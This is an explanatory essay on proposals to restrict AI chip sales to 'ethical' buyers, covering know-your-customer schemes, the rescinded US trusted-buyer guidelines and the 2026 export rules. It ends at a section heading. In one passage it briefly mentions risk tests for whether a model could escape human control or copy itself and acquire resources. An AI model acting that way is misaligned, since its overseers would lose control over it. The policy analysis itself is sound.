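# Defining an "ethical" AI company in rules on who may buy restricted chips

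## The idea of selling AI chips only to ethical companies

Under proposals to sell AI chips only to ethical companies, a company could buy the processors used to train and run large AI systems only after showing a regulator that it is safe or responsible enough to have them. Supporters focus on chips because they are physical, expensive and come from very few firms, while software and research spread easily. The United States already requires sellers to get permission before shipping certain chips to certain foreign buyers, mainly for national security. Under the newer proposals, regulators would also judge the buyer's conduct.

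To judge whether a company is ethical enough to buy restricted hardware, a regulator would need an eligibility test, meaning the legal conditions a buyer must meet before it may receive that hardware. Restricted hardware means advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, when their sale needs government permission for at least some buyers. An inspector can check a buyer's address and count its chips, but it is much less clear that anyone can check its ethics. Bank supervisors, arms-export offices, drug regulators and the advisers of Norway's state investment fund have all had to attempt something similar.

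### Why a few firms control the supply

Advanced AI chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens. Developers link hundreds or thousands of these chips in a data centre to train a large model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk about regulating the chips, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, put the price of the Nvidia chips then in common use at $10,000 to $40,000 each. The essay distinguished them from the weaker processors in cars and appliances, and from gaming chips that are as powerful but exchange data more slowly.

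Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips and has them made mainly by TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). It depends on ASML, a Dutch firm and the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Any rival would find these machines hard to replicate. CSET's *The Chip-Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual-Use Concerns* gives older figures for one machine, which had more than 100,000 parts, cost about $120 million and was shipped in 40 freight containers.

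The monopoly has limits. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms make small amounts of near-frontier chips without EUV machines, by using an older kind of lithography and absorbing the extra cost. A company that failed a Western test might therefore find another supplier, though an inferior one. Chips are also scarce, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that each one exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. While the shortage lasts, an eligibility test also determines who gets chips sooner, so companies that expect to pass have a commercial interest in its wording.

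### From the machine maker to the chip buyer

Yglesias (2022), an American policy columnist, presented an early public version of the idea in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*. He asked why several AI companies whose leaders said their work might end in human extinction did not isolate their systems from the internet, a precaution the law requires for computers that deal with nuclear weapons. He blamed competition, because a company that accepted slow and awkward precautions would lose ground to a careless one. Governments usually solve that problem by binding every firm at once, but a rule that bound only American firms might give Chinese firms the lead.

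ASML offered a way around this, because every maker of leading chips needs its machines and every AI developer needs the chips. A government could in theory let ASML sell only to chipmakers who accept certain conditions. Yglesias immediately conceded that the analysis "doesn't yield specific answers about what the rules should be". In several days of conversation at a conference, he had found no one with a compelling plan. The candidates he heard were firmware that would let someone shut chips down remotely and a cap on how many chips a user can link together. Both would restrict chips regardless of who owned them, and the column proposed no test of companies.

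A later forum proposal did cover companies. Under it, the European Union would tell ASML to serve only "compliant" foundries (chip factories), meaning those that let only "compliant AI companies" use their chips. The proposal's appeal is that an AI company could not escape the rule by moving to a laxer country, since it would need chips there too. But whether a foundry complies depends on whether its customers do, and the proposal did not define a compliant AI company. The end user may also be hard to identify. ASML knows which foundry has its machine, and the foundry knows which firm ordered the chips, but the end user may be several sales further on. People who replied to the proposal added that the Dutch government, not the EU, controls ASML's exports, and that ASML might itself threaten to relocate.

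*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts with the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks already carry out, require a seller to establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and what the customer intends to do. Renting also gives a regulator more control than a sale does, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

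Providers charge by the hour for each chip, so the scheme would use billing records to work out how many calculations a customer has bought in total. A customer approaching a set total would have to prove its incorporation and name its directors and owners, and the provider would check this information against government registries. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the total at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, which estimates at the time said had cost $50 million, so that the requirements would apply only to companies able to meet them. The provider would keep monitoring for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government.

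Egan and Heim treated safety as a possible later addition to this scheme. Seven leading American AI companies had by then made voluntary, unenforceable promises to the White House. If the government made those promises compulsory, Egan and Heim wrote, the provider could also ask for confirmation of a customer's "safe-development practices" before granting access. They cited Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted the United States to go further and limit sales of its best chips to buyers that accept minimum standards.

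Egan and Heim give safe development one line in their list of possible requirements, with cybersecurity standards as the only example. Most of the signs of high risk they would have providers look for concern other things, such as a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, ties to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source, and these are easier to establish. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider would struggle to verify even what a customer says it is using the computers for, because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. A provider that cannot verify this can hardly vouch for how safely the customer works.

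The most detailed recent version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race towards AI that surpasses humans, and describes how the following years might go. The agreement depends on controlling chips. The two governments would tell chip designers and factories to supply "only to licensed customers" and would send auditors to check, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. A second Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, lists the duties of buyers and data centres. Buyers such as Google would register with the government, submit to inspections and need further permission to resell chips. The data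 centres that house the chips would also register, and would have to show strong protection against cyber-attack. Those that train AI would publish basic facts about their operations and let outsiders verify what code they run.

Alexander guesses that all this would raise chip prices by a few per cent. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one objection was that researchers might discover and publish a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, and controls on chip buyers would then not help. Defenders replied that the plan also tries to slow that kind of progress. For registration under Plan A, an inspector would check where the chips are, how well the building is protected and what is running inside it. Alexander's list does not require anyone to judge whether a company such as Google is ethical.

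### Four meanings of "ethical"

The Asterisk essay warned that a system for controlling chips is "only as good as the standards it enforces". People who want such standards have had at least four different kinds in mind.

One meaning of "ethical" is a low risk of catastrophe. In that essay, the author favoured this meaning and focused on whether a company's models could help terrorists build weapons, enable cyberattacks or escape human control. An early test checked whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. Judging these risks requires technical evidence, and the author admitted in 2023 that methods for evaluating advanced models were at an early stage.

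Respect for human rights concerns how people use AI systems, especially how police forces, armies and employers use them on people who cannot refuse. Egan and Heim list human rights abuses among the reasons for US chip controls, and the January 2025 US guidelines for trusted chip buyers include a clause on such abuses.

A company has honest corporate character if it tells regulators the truth, keeps its promises and is open about who owns it. The other three depend on this honesty because much of the evidence about an AI company comes from the company itself. AI laws and initiatives in the EU, the United States and China include self-reporting by developers, but the United Nations paper says that this cannot replace outside verification.

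"Ethical" could also mean loyal to a government's aims. Yglesias observed that American pressure on the Dutch to block ASML's exports to China was foreign policy and not really about the global risk from AI. Governments seldom describe such loyalty as ethics, but it has shaped most existing chip controls, and words like "trusted" and "responsible" can easily come to mean it.

A company can meet one definition of "ethical" and fail another. For example, a firm might sell only software that recognises faces in street-camera footage, and sell it only to a police force that uses it to follow members of a religious minority. Its models are too narrow to cause a catastrophe, so it would pass a test based on catastrophic risk but fail one based on human rights. If the police belong to the government that issues the chip licences, the firm would probably pass a test of loyalty as well. If a law required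 only that buyers be "ethical", an official could choose whichever definition gave the answer they wanted.

### What an eligibility test has to contain

An eligibility test needs more than a definition of "ethical." Any such test has five parts, and if a proposal omits one, someone else will have to supply it later.

- Whom the regulator judges. It might be the company that signs the contract, its parent, its owners or its tenants. A government could also avoid judging companies at all, and regulate what anyone does with the chips.
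- The standard the buyer has to meet.
- The evidence, which may be the buyer's own statements, public records, an inspection or a technical test.
- The judge. This could be a ministry, an independent agency, a private auditor or the seller.
- The appeal open to a buyer that the judge refuses, including whether it learns the reasons.

Egan and Heim's scheme is fairly complete on the first four points. Providers would use company documents and patterns of use to check customers above a set amount of computing power, and those customers' owners, against government lists and risk profiles. Providers would also keep records of refusals to help investigators and show compliance, but the list of requirements includes no way for a refused customer to appeal.

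The second part, the standard, can be written as either a rule or what lawyers call a standard in a narrower sense. A rule specifies in advance which facts settle a case, while a standard, such as "fit and proper", leaves judgement to the decision-maker. Egan and Heim borrow an American definition from money-laundering law that contains both. Under this definition, a company's "beneficial owner" is anyone who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it or exercises "substantial control" over it. A clerk can check the 25 per cent threshold against a share register. Deciding who has "substantial control" takes judgement, but this test covers someone who holds only 24 per cent of the company and makes all its decisions.

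Rules are easy to dodge because they are predictable. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their money across days and accounts, until Congress made the practice a crime. An AI developer could similarly divide a large project among several cloud companies. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. As methods improve, a model of a given ability takes less computing power to build, so dangerous projects can fall below a threshold that once covered them.

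A standard handles evasion and change better than a rule does, but it gives the official more power. That creates a risk of capture, where a regulator's decisions come to favour the companies it regulates, and of arbitrary exclusion, where a regulator turns a buyer away for reasons that are unstated, inconsistent or unrelated to the purpose of the law. A limit on total calculations is a rule, while a requirement for "safe-development practices" is a standard until somebody lists the practices. For now, most of what people mean by an ethical AI company is also a standard.

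### Foreign buyers and domestic buyers

The law treats foreign buyers very differently from domestic ones. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on chips. It has no direct authority over a data centre in another country, but it can forbid an American seller to ship chips there unless the buyer meets its conditions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a recent use of this power, a November 2026 rule that restricts sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. American controls also apply to some foreign products that contain American parts, even when the sale takes place entirely outside the United States.

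When Nvidia sells chips to an American developer for a data centre in Texas, the chips cross no border, so export law gives BIS no general power to vet the buyer. A test that covered domestic companies would need a new statute, as would Plan A's registration of buyers such as Google. According to the *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, written before the 2024 election, even a simple register of chips was unlikely to get through a gridlocked Congress, and BIS had too little money to be sure of enforcing one.

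The ASML proposal looks cleverer here because Dutch conditions on machines in Taiwan would affect American AI companies without a vote in Congress. But the Dutch government would then decide which American companies comply. A test based on American export law would cover the foreign customers of American chipmakers but not OpenAI and Anthropic at home, two of the companies whose conduct led Yglesias to look for a way to put pressure on the industry.

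## The US trusted-buyer guidelines of January 2025

Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations is the closest US law has come to an ethical test for chip buyers. It sets guidelines for companies that run data centres abroad. BIS published it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies, and capped the computing power most other countries could import. An operator that met the guidelines could become a validated end user (VEU), a buyer approved in advance. Sellers can ship listed items to a VEU without a licence for each sale. The 19 clauses include a requirement to respect human rights, as well as rules on shareholders and on physical security, including guards and windows.

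The guidelines were never put into practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The text still shows which parts of a buyer's trustworthiness US officials managed to turn into checkable facts and which they left to reviewers' judgement.

### The older VEU programme

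The VEU procedures date from 2007, and the original programme covers buyers in China and India. In October 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres in other countries where exports of advanced chips need a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. The aim, according to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), was "quick and reliable export" of the equipment a data centre needs. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that BIS might ask applicants for detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there.

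The November 2024 version of BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists the factors that officials weigh. They consider whether the buyer has a record of using goods only for appropriate purposes, has obeyed US export controls, and can guard against misuse and diversion, which means passing controlled goods to an unauthorised person or use. They also consider its plans for controlling the technology, its relationships with American and foreign companies, and its willingness to let US officials inspect the site. Some factors concern the buyer's government, such as the quality of its export controls. Officials may consider factors beyond those listed, but the list does not mention human rights.

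Under the same section, an approved data centre operator must report twice a year on the equipment it has received, how it is using its computing power, who its customers are and what they are using that power for. It must also tell BIS promptly about any important change to what it said in its application. A buyer that is refused approval can still apply for ordinary licences and faces no new licence requirement.

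### How the committee votes

The End-User Review Committee makes the decision. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. Under the procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee has 30 days to decide once all its members have a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant.

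Approval requires a unanimous vote, so any one department can block a buyer. Removing a buyer's status takes only a majority, which means three votes if just the four named departments take part. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the same committee can add a company to the Entity List, the main US export blacklist, by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Both sets of rules favour caution, because a single department can keep a company out of the trusted programme or on the blacklist.

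A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can take it to a more senior body, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The VEU procedures give the applicant no equivalent step. A Commerce official must tell the applicant what was decided but does not have to give reasons.

Companies can lose the status. Under the older programme, BIS (2025) withdrew it from the Chinese unit of SK hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, effective at the end of that year.

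### Conditions an auditor could check

Supplement No. 10 is much more specific than the older factors. It covers two forms of data centre VEU. Universal status let companies based in the United States or a close ally build in many countries under one approval. National status was open to a wider range of companies but tied to a particular country. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, explains that applicants for national status had to own their computing capacity and pass a review by several agencies. Neither status was available for data centres in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The guidelines treat Macau like those countries throughout, so "embargoed countries" below includes it.

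Clause 6 limits where a company with universal status may put its computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in US export rules. A company adds up the TPP of all the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries own. It may place no more than 25% of that total outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company must also keep at least 50% in the United States.

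For example, an American company with 100,000 identical chips could place up to 50,000 abroad. Of those, up to 25,000 could go outside the allied group, including at most 7,000 in Brazil. Because the limits are percentages, the company could send more chips to Brazil by buying more for use in the United States. An auditor with a full inventory could check compliance by arithmetic, without learning anything about how the company behaves.

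Clause 10 requires the operator to give BIS an inventory every February and August. The operator must count its advanced chips at each facility, by type, and account for any that it has lost, damaged, moved or resold. An auditor could compare this count with the sellers' invoices and then inspect the machines. The clause therefore discourages diversion, since a company that had secretly passed on 500 chips would have to explain their absence or lie about it. Clause 11 requires the operator to keep records for five years and notify BIS of any failure to meet the guidelines.

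The security clauses rely mostly on standards that other parts of the US government had already written. Data centres must meet the government's security requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, plus nine further controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Every year, an outside firm that has already certified a cloud service at that level must certify that the data centre complies. The physical requirements include windowless server rooms and either a guard on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

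Clause 15 sets a numerical threshold for protecting AI models from theft. A model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. For every connection through which weights might leak, the operator must work out how fast data can flow out. If a thief could extract the weights in six months or less at that rate, the operator must restrict the connection to a narrow, well-defined channel. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the threshold is an average of about 63 kilobytes per second. An engineer can measure whether a connection exceeds that rate, but the operator must also judge what rate the connection needs for its legitimate work, and engineers might disagree about that.

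Clause 18 would bar staff from entering a data centre without an escort if they have ever worked for the government of an embargoed country, in any job. An auditor could easily check this from a CV, but the clause would exclude some of the wrong people. It does not distinguish a former intelligence officer from a technician who spent a summer as a clerk in a Chinese city's parks department.

### Ownership and military ties

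The clauses on ownership and military links leave much more room for judgement, though they look like rules. Under a precise duty in Clause 3, the operator must report every stake held in it by an investor from an embargoed country or on a US blacklist. The exception is for investments of under 1% or $1 million, whichever is lower, in companies whose shares trade mainly on an American or allied exchange. A company worth $10 billion would therefore have to report such an investor who held $1 million of its shares, or one ten-thousandth. Large listed companies often cannot tell who is behind holdings of that size, because banks and brokers hold shares for their clients.

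Clause 13 requires a harder judgment about whether anyone in an embargoed country has ownership, control or influence over the operator. It uses a test from the security manual for American defence contractors and adds other considerations, such as the operator's financial health and any intelligence concerns about its managers. The last item is any other factor that shows foreign interests could influence the company. Like the "substantial control" test in American money-laundering law, this catch-all covers an investor who has arranged to stay below every numerical threshold. It also lets an official refuse a company because of a suspicion that the company is never told about.

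Clause 2 requires the operator, its parents, its subsidiaries and their staff at work to be "free of ties" to military and military-intelligence bodies that meet two existing definitions in the regulations. Ties "include" research agreements and joint activities, so the list is open-ended, and the clause sets no minimum for what counts as a tie. An auditor could search for contracts with a listed military institute, but whether an engineer has created a tie by writing one paper with a researcher there is a matter of opinion. A large company could hardly prove that none of its employees had written such a paper.

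Other conditions concern loyalty to American policy. A foreign operator would have to follow US restrictions on investment abroad as if it were American, and show that it no longer depended on advanced chips from companies based in embargoed countries. A data centre that bought Chinese AI chips because they were cheaper would violate this condition even if it treated everyone well. A company based outside the allied group could also lose its approval without changing anything itself. Its national status depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States, and BIS could revoke that status if either government ended the arrangement.

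Most of the 19 clauses concern security and alignment with the United States. None requires an operator to test AI models for dangerous abilities or to publish a safety framework, which is a company's account of the dangers it tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. Clause 7 restricts the training of the most advanced models, but the restriction depends on where the training happens and where the customer is based. The guidelines end with an exemption stating that they do not prevent a company from deliberately publishing its model weights. A company could therefore remain a trusted buyer after publishing a dangerous model, even though it could lose that status if the same model leaked through a poorly protected connection.

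### The human rights clauses

Two clauses deal with human rights. Clause 1 requires the company to have "a credible plan to or demonstrated track record of respecting human rights", so a new company can qualify on its plans. If the data centre will be in a country outside the allied group, the company also needs a clear and feasible plan for respecting human rights there. The clause does not specify which rights it covers, what a plan must contain or how far back a track record goes.

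Clause 9 makes the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody uses the chips to support activities that enable human rights abuses or "repression of democracy". BIS made this more concrete by giving examples, namely censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, and abusive schemes to collect and analyse genetic data. A contract to run face recognition for the secret police is easier to assess than an abstract commitment to rights. But "arbitrary", "unlawful" and "abusive" all need interpreting, and whether surveillance is "unlawful" depends on whose law applies. Surveillance that violates international human rights law may be legal in the country that carries it out.

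One part of clause 9 avoids this problem. BIS may inform an operator that a particular military or intelligence body could enable abuses, and the operator must then not support it. Officials still have to judge that body, but only once, and the operator then just checks its customers against a list of names. The operator must itself judge any customers that BIS has not named, often without being able to see what they are doing on its machines.

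The clause also extended the reach of export controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. A data centre abroad could therefore legally rent chips to customers who could not have bought them. Under the guidelines, an operator would have accepted limits on its customers' conduct as a condition of getting the chips.

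Two reasonable officials could disagree about how to apply the clause on the company's own record. In a hypothetical case, a telephone company partly owned by its government applies to run a data centre in a country outside the allied group. Four years ago, the company gave local police, who had a valid court order, the location records of people who had attended a banned protest. Since then it has adopted a human rights policy, hired a lawyer to review police requests and promised to publish the number of requests it receives each year.

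An official at the Commerce Department recommends approval. The clause accepts either a credible plan or a good record, and this plan has a named person in charge and a published figure that outsiders can track. The company broke no law four years ago, and its managers might have gone to prison if they had refused.

An official at the State Department recommends refusal. The law on police requests has not changed, so the next court order will have the same result regardless of the policy. A plan that the company cannot legally carry out is not credible, and the company's only record is bad.

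Both officials have read the clause correctly and agree on every fact, so an investigation would not settle their disagreement. They disagree about whether a company can respect human rights while obeying a law that violates them, and about whether a bad record counts against a plan when the text asks for only one of the two. Because approval must be unanimous, the State Department's view prevails unless Commerce persuades the senior committee to overrule it. In practice, new applicants would have to meet the strictest department's human rights standard.

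Another company with the same history might fare better if a different State Department official handled its case, or if the United States badly wanted a deal with its government. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the two companies were treated differently on principle or as a diplomatic favour. BIS could have reduced this risk by publishing examples of plans it considered credible, or by specifying how to treat conduct that local law compels, but the guidelines do neither.

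### How far courts can review a decision

A buyer that thought the committee had treated it unfairly would struggle to challenge the decision in court. Companies can usually sue over an American agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers over chips, exempts functions exercised under it from that review.

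A company can still bring narrower claims. It can argue that the government violated the Constitution, but foreign companies with no presence or property in the United States generally cannot rely on constitutional protections, and many applicants for VEU status would have been in that position. It can also argue that the agency plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Entity List listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker that argued Congress had not authorised blacklisting over human rights. The court found that the company had not shown it was likely to meet the demanding test for such claims.

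Secrecy makes a refusal even harder to challenge. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the public cannot see information from licence applications unless the Secretary of Commerce or the head of BIS agrees to release it. A refused company would therefore have little chance of finding out whether a similar competitor had received a licence, which leaves it with weak protection against arbitrary exclusion. A company can see for itself whether it complied with a clause about windows, so this matters more for a clause about credible plans.

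The arguments for these limits are that export decisions may depend on intelligence the government cannot reveal in open court, and that a lawsuit lasting years could delay an urgent restriction. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, which lets it respond quickly when smugglers find a new route. The same exemption lets a new administration abandon a set of conditions almost as quickly, as happened with the guidelines.

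### Non-enforcement and repeal

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply (BIS, 2025). They had a further eight months for three of the security clauses, including yearly certification and staff vetting, but not for the human rights clauses.

On 13 May 2025, under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It also promised to rescind the rule formally, but this took another 18 months. Until then, the text, including its detailed human rights condition, stayed in the regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* still reproduced all 19 clauses in August 2026.

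Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department could do this by press release. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days to strike it down through a special procedure. The department replied that it had made no new rule and had only announced the start of a longer process and explained how it would use its enforcement discretion.

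In its opinion of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO agreed that the announced plan to rescind the Diffusion Rule was not yet a final decision, and noted that the rule was still legally in effect. But it found that the refusal to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. GAO reasoned that an agency may choose which violations to pursue first, but the department had set aside all of the rule's requirements at once and had itself predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO therefore concluded that the announcement counted as a rule and that the department should have sent it to Congress.

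The opinion concerned the rights of Congress. It did not give chip buyers a way to challenge the department or bring the guidelines into operation. Six months later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, which it said "has never been enforced". The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and relies mainly on the locations of data centres and their customers' headquarters.

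The rescission covers Supplement No. 10, which BIS created as part of the Diffusion Rule. It is less clear whether the October 2024 data centre programme survives, because it predates that rule. Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS also removed the data centre VEU framework from § 748.15. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes the weaker claim that BIS removed "most" of the Diffusion Rule. It names two surviving provisions, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over certain foreign-made chips, neither of which is a VEU provision.

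None of these accounts lists the general VEU programme for China and India among the repeals, so this original programme appears to survive. The human rights guidelines appear to be gone, and the data centre version probably is too, although only one newsletter reports its removal. The general programme's remaining factors let officials consider almost anything about a buyer but do not require them to ask about human rights.

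## The US chip export rules of 2026: location, ownership and certificates

Since dropping the trusted-buyer guidelines, US officials have relied on simpler questions for most sales: where the chips will be, where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its head office, and what the seller has certified in writing. Two rules from 2026 contain most of the conditions. The January rule reopened sales of fairly powerful chips to China, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese companies to rent better chips located outside China. A company can't qualify under either rule by developing AI safely or treating people well.

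### Selling H200-class chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to "approved customers" in China, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The H200 is a version of Nvidia's older H100 with more and faster memory. Officials vet the customers to some extent, but many of the conditions that followed concern the chips themselves and their supply in the United States.

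Those conditions are in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials previously reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning they would normally refuse. If the chip falls below two performance limits and the seller provides nine certifications, they now decide case by case. Applications without these certifications still face the presumption of denial, and officials can refuse an application even when it includes all nine.

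The chip's TPP must be below 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This prevents Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did under earlier controls.

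One certification requires the seller to show that exports to China would not delay any existing or new order for any of its advanced chips for use in the United States. The seller must also show that making the chips for China would not take foundry capacity that would otherwise be used for equally advanced or better chips for American customers. A seller can document its own orders, but the claim about foundries is harder to check because it depends on what a factory in Taiwan would have made instead.

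The rule also caps the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers for domestic use since it went on sale. For example, if US customers had received 600,000 H200s, Nvidia could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau. If it had already sent 290,000, a Chinese hospital group, even with a spotless record, could get at most 10,000 until US customers received more.

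Five of the nine certifications concern the buyer and its customers, but the seller makes them. The seller confirms that the chips are not for the military, military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and that no blacklisted party will use them, in person or remotely. It also passes on the buyer's account of its KYC checks, describes the buyer's physical security, and lists any remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS promises to check the relevant parts routinely, but it would need the Chinese authorities' cooperation to inspect a data centre in China.

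If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop those customers from publishing a model for anyone to download, as several leading Chinese developers do. The 2025 guidelines had expressly allowed trusted buyers to publish their models. This condition comes closer than any other in the rule to regulating how a company handles its models, but it restricts who receives a model regardless of whether the model is dangerous.

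The strongest evidence comes from independent testing, which the rules require for the chips but not for the buyer's checks on its customers. Before each shipment, an outside laboratory must confirm the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. It may test a sample that it selects. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason.

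The more lenient review applies only to buyers located in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted the same H200s for a subsidiary's data centre in Malaysia, officials would start from a presumption of denial, even though the company's conduct would be the same in both places.

### The 25% payment

The January rule covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States before they go to China. When they enter, the US government collects 25% of their value.

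The law firm Pillsbury describes the charge as a narrow tariff, created by a presidential proclamation. It applies to chips whose computing power and memory bandwidth fall within two tight ranges, and the White House named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The tariff on a $100 million shipment would be $25 million. The US Constitution bans taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips as imports.

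The tariff gives the government a financial interest in approving licences, because each sale brings in revenue. A buyer's willingness to bear the cost is not evidence of how it will use the chips.

### The worldwide licence that officials drafted and withdrew

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies draft export rules that would have applied to almost every country. Companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026).

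The conditions depended on the size of the purchase. The trade publication Capacity reported that a buyer of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a much newer and faster model than the H200, would have had a fairly simple review. Buyers building larger clusters would have needed clearance before applying for a licence. They might also have had to disclose their business models in detail and let US officials visit their data centres.

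The top tier was for a single company that owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country. The host government would have had to take part in the approval. According to the market research firm TrendForce, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, the United States would have allowed such exports only to allies that gave strict security commitments and made "matching" investments in American AI infrastructure. The draft did not specify how much investment would match a given number of chips. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, citing a document they had seen, described the requirement more loosely, as either security guarantees or investment in American data centres.

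Few projects would have reached that tier. TrendForce mentions the British company NScale, which planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe. A company that did reach the tier would have depended on its government's spending for access. A careful French developer could have lost its chips because France declined to pay for data centres in the United States, and the developer could not have prevented this by improving its own behaviour.

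The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it out. The government gave no reason in its notice. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters that the document "was always a draft and remains a draft". A week earlier, the department had told Axios it would not return to the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" rule, although the draft, like that rule, would have required licences for most of the world.

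### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department had announced that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they operated elsewhere, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported. The guidance left another gap because it did not cover renting chips, which remained legal.

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, in any country, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Sellers, foundries and data centres must also investigate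 who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

The duty continues after the sale. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator whose data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers must obtain a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

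BIS justifies the restriction by the harm that advanced models could do, such as helping people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-attacks. People who define "ethical" as a low risk of catastrophe also worry about these dangers. But BIS judges the danger by where a company has its head office, and does not require anyone to examine the company's models.

BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS, which handles the licences, must therefore apply a test that other officials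 designed. The public could comment only after the rule had taken effect, so licence applicants had no formal chance to point out mistakes beforehand.

### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

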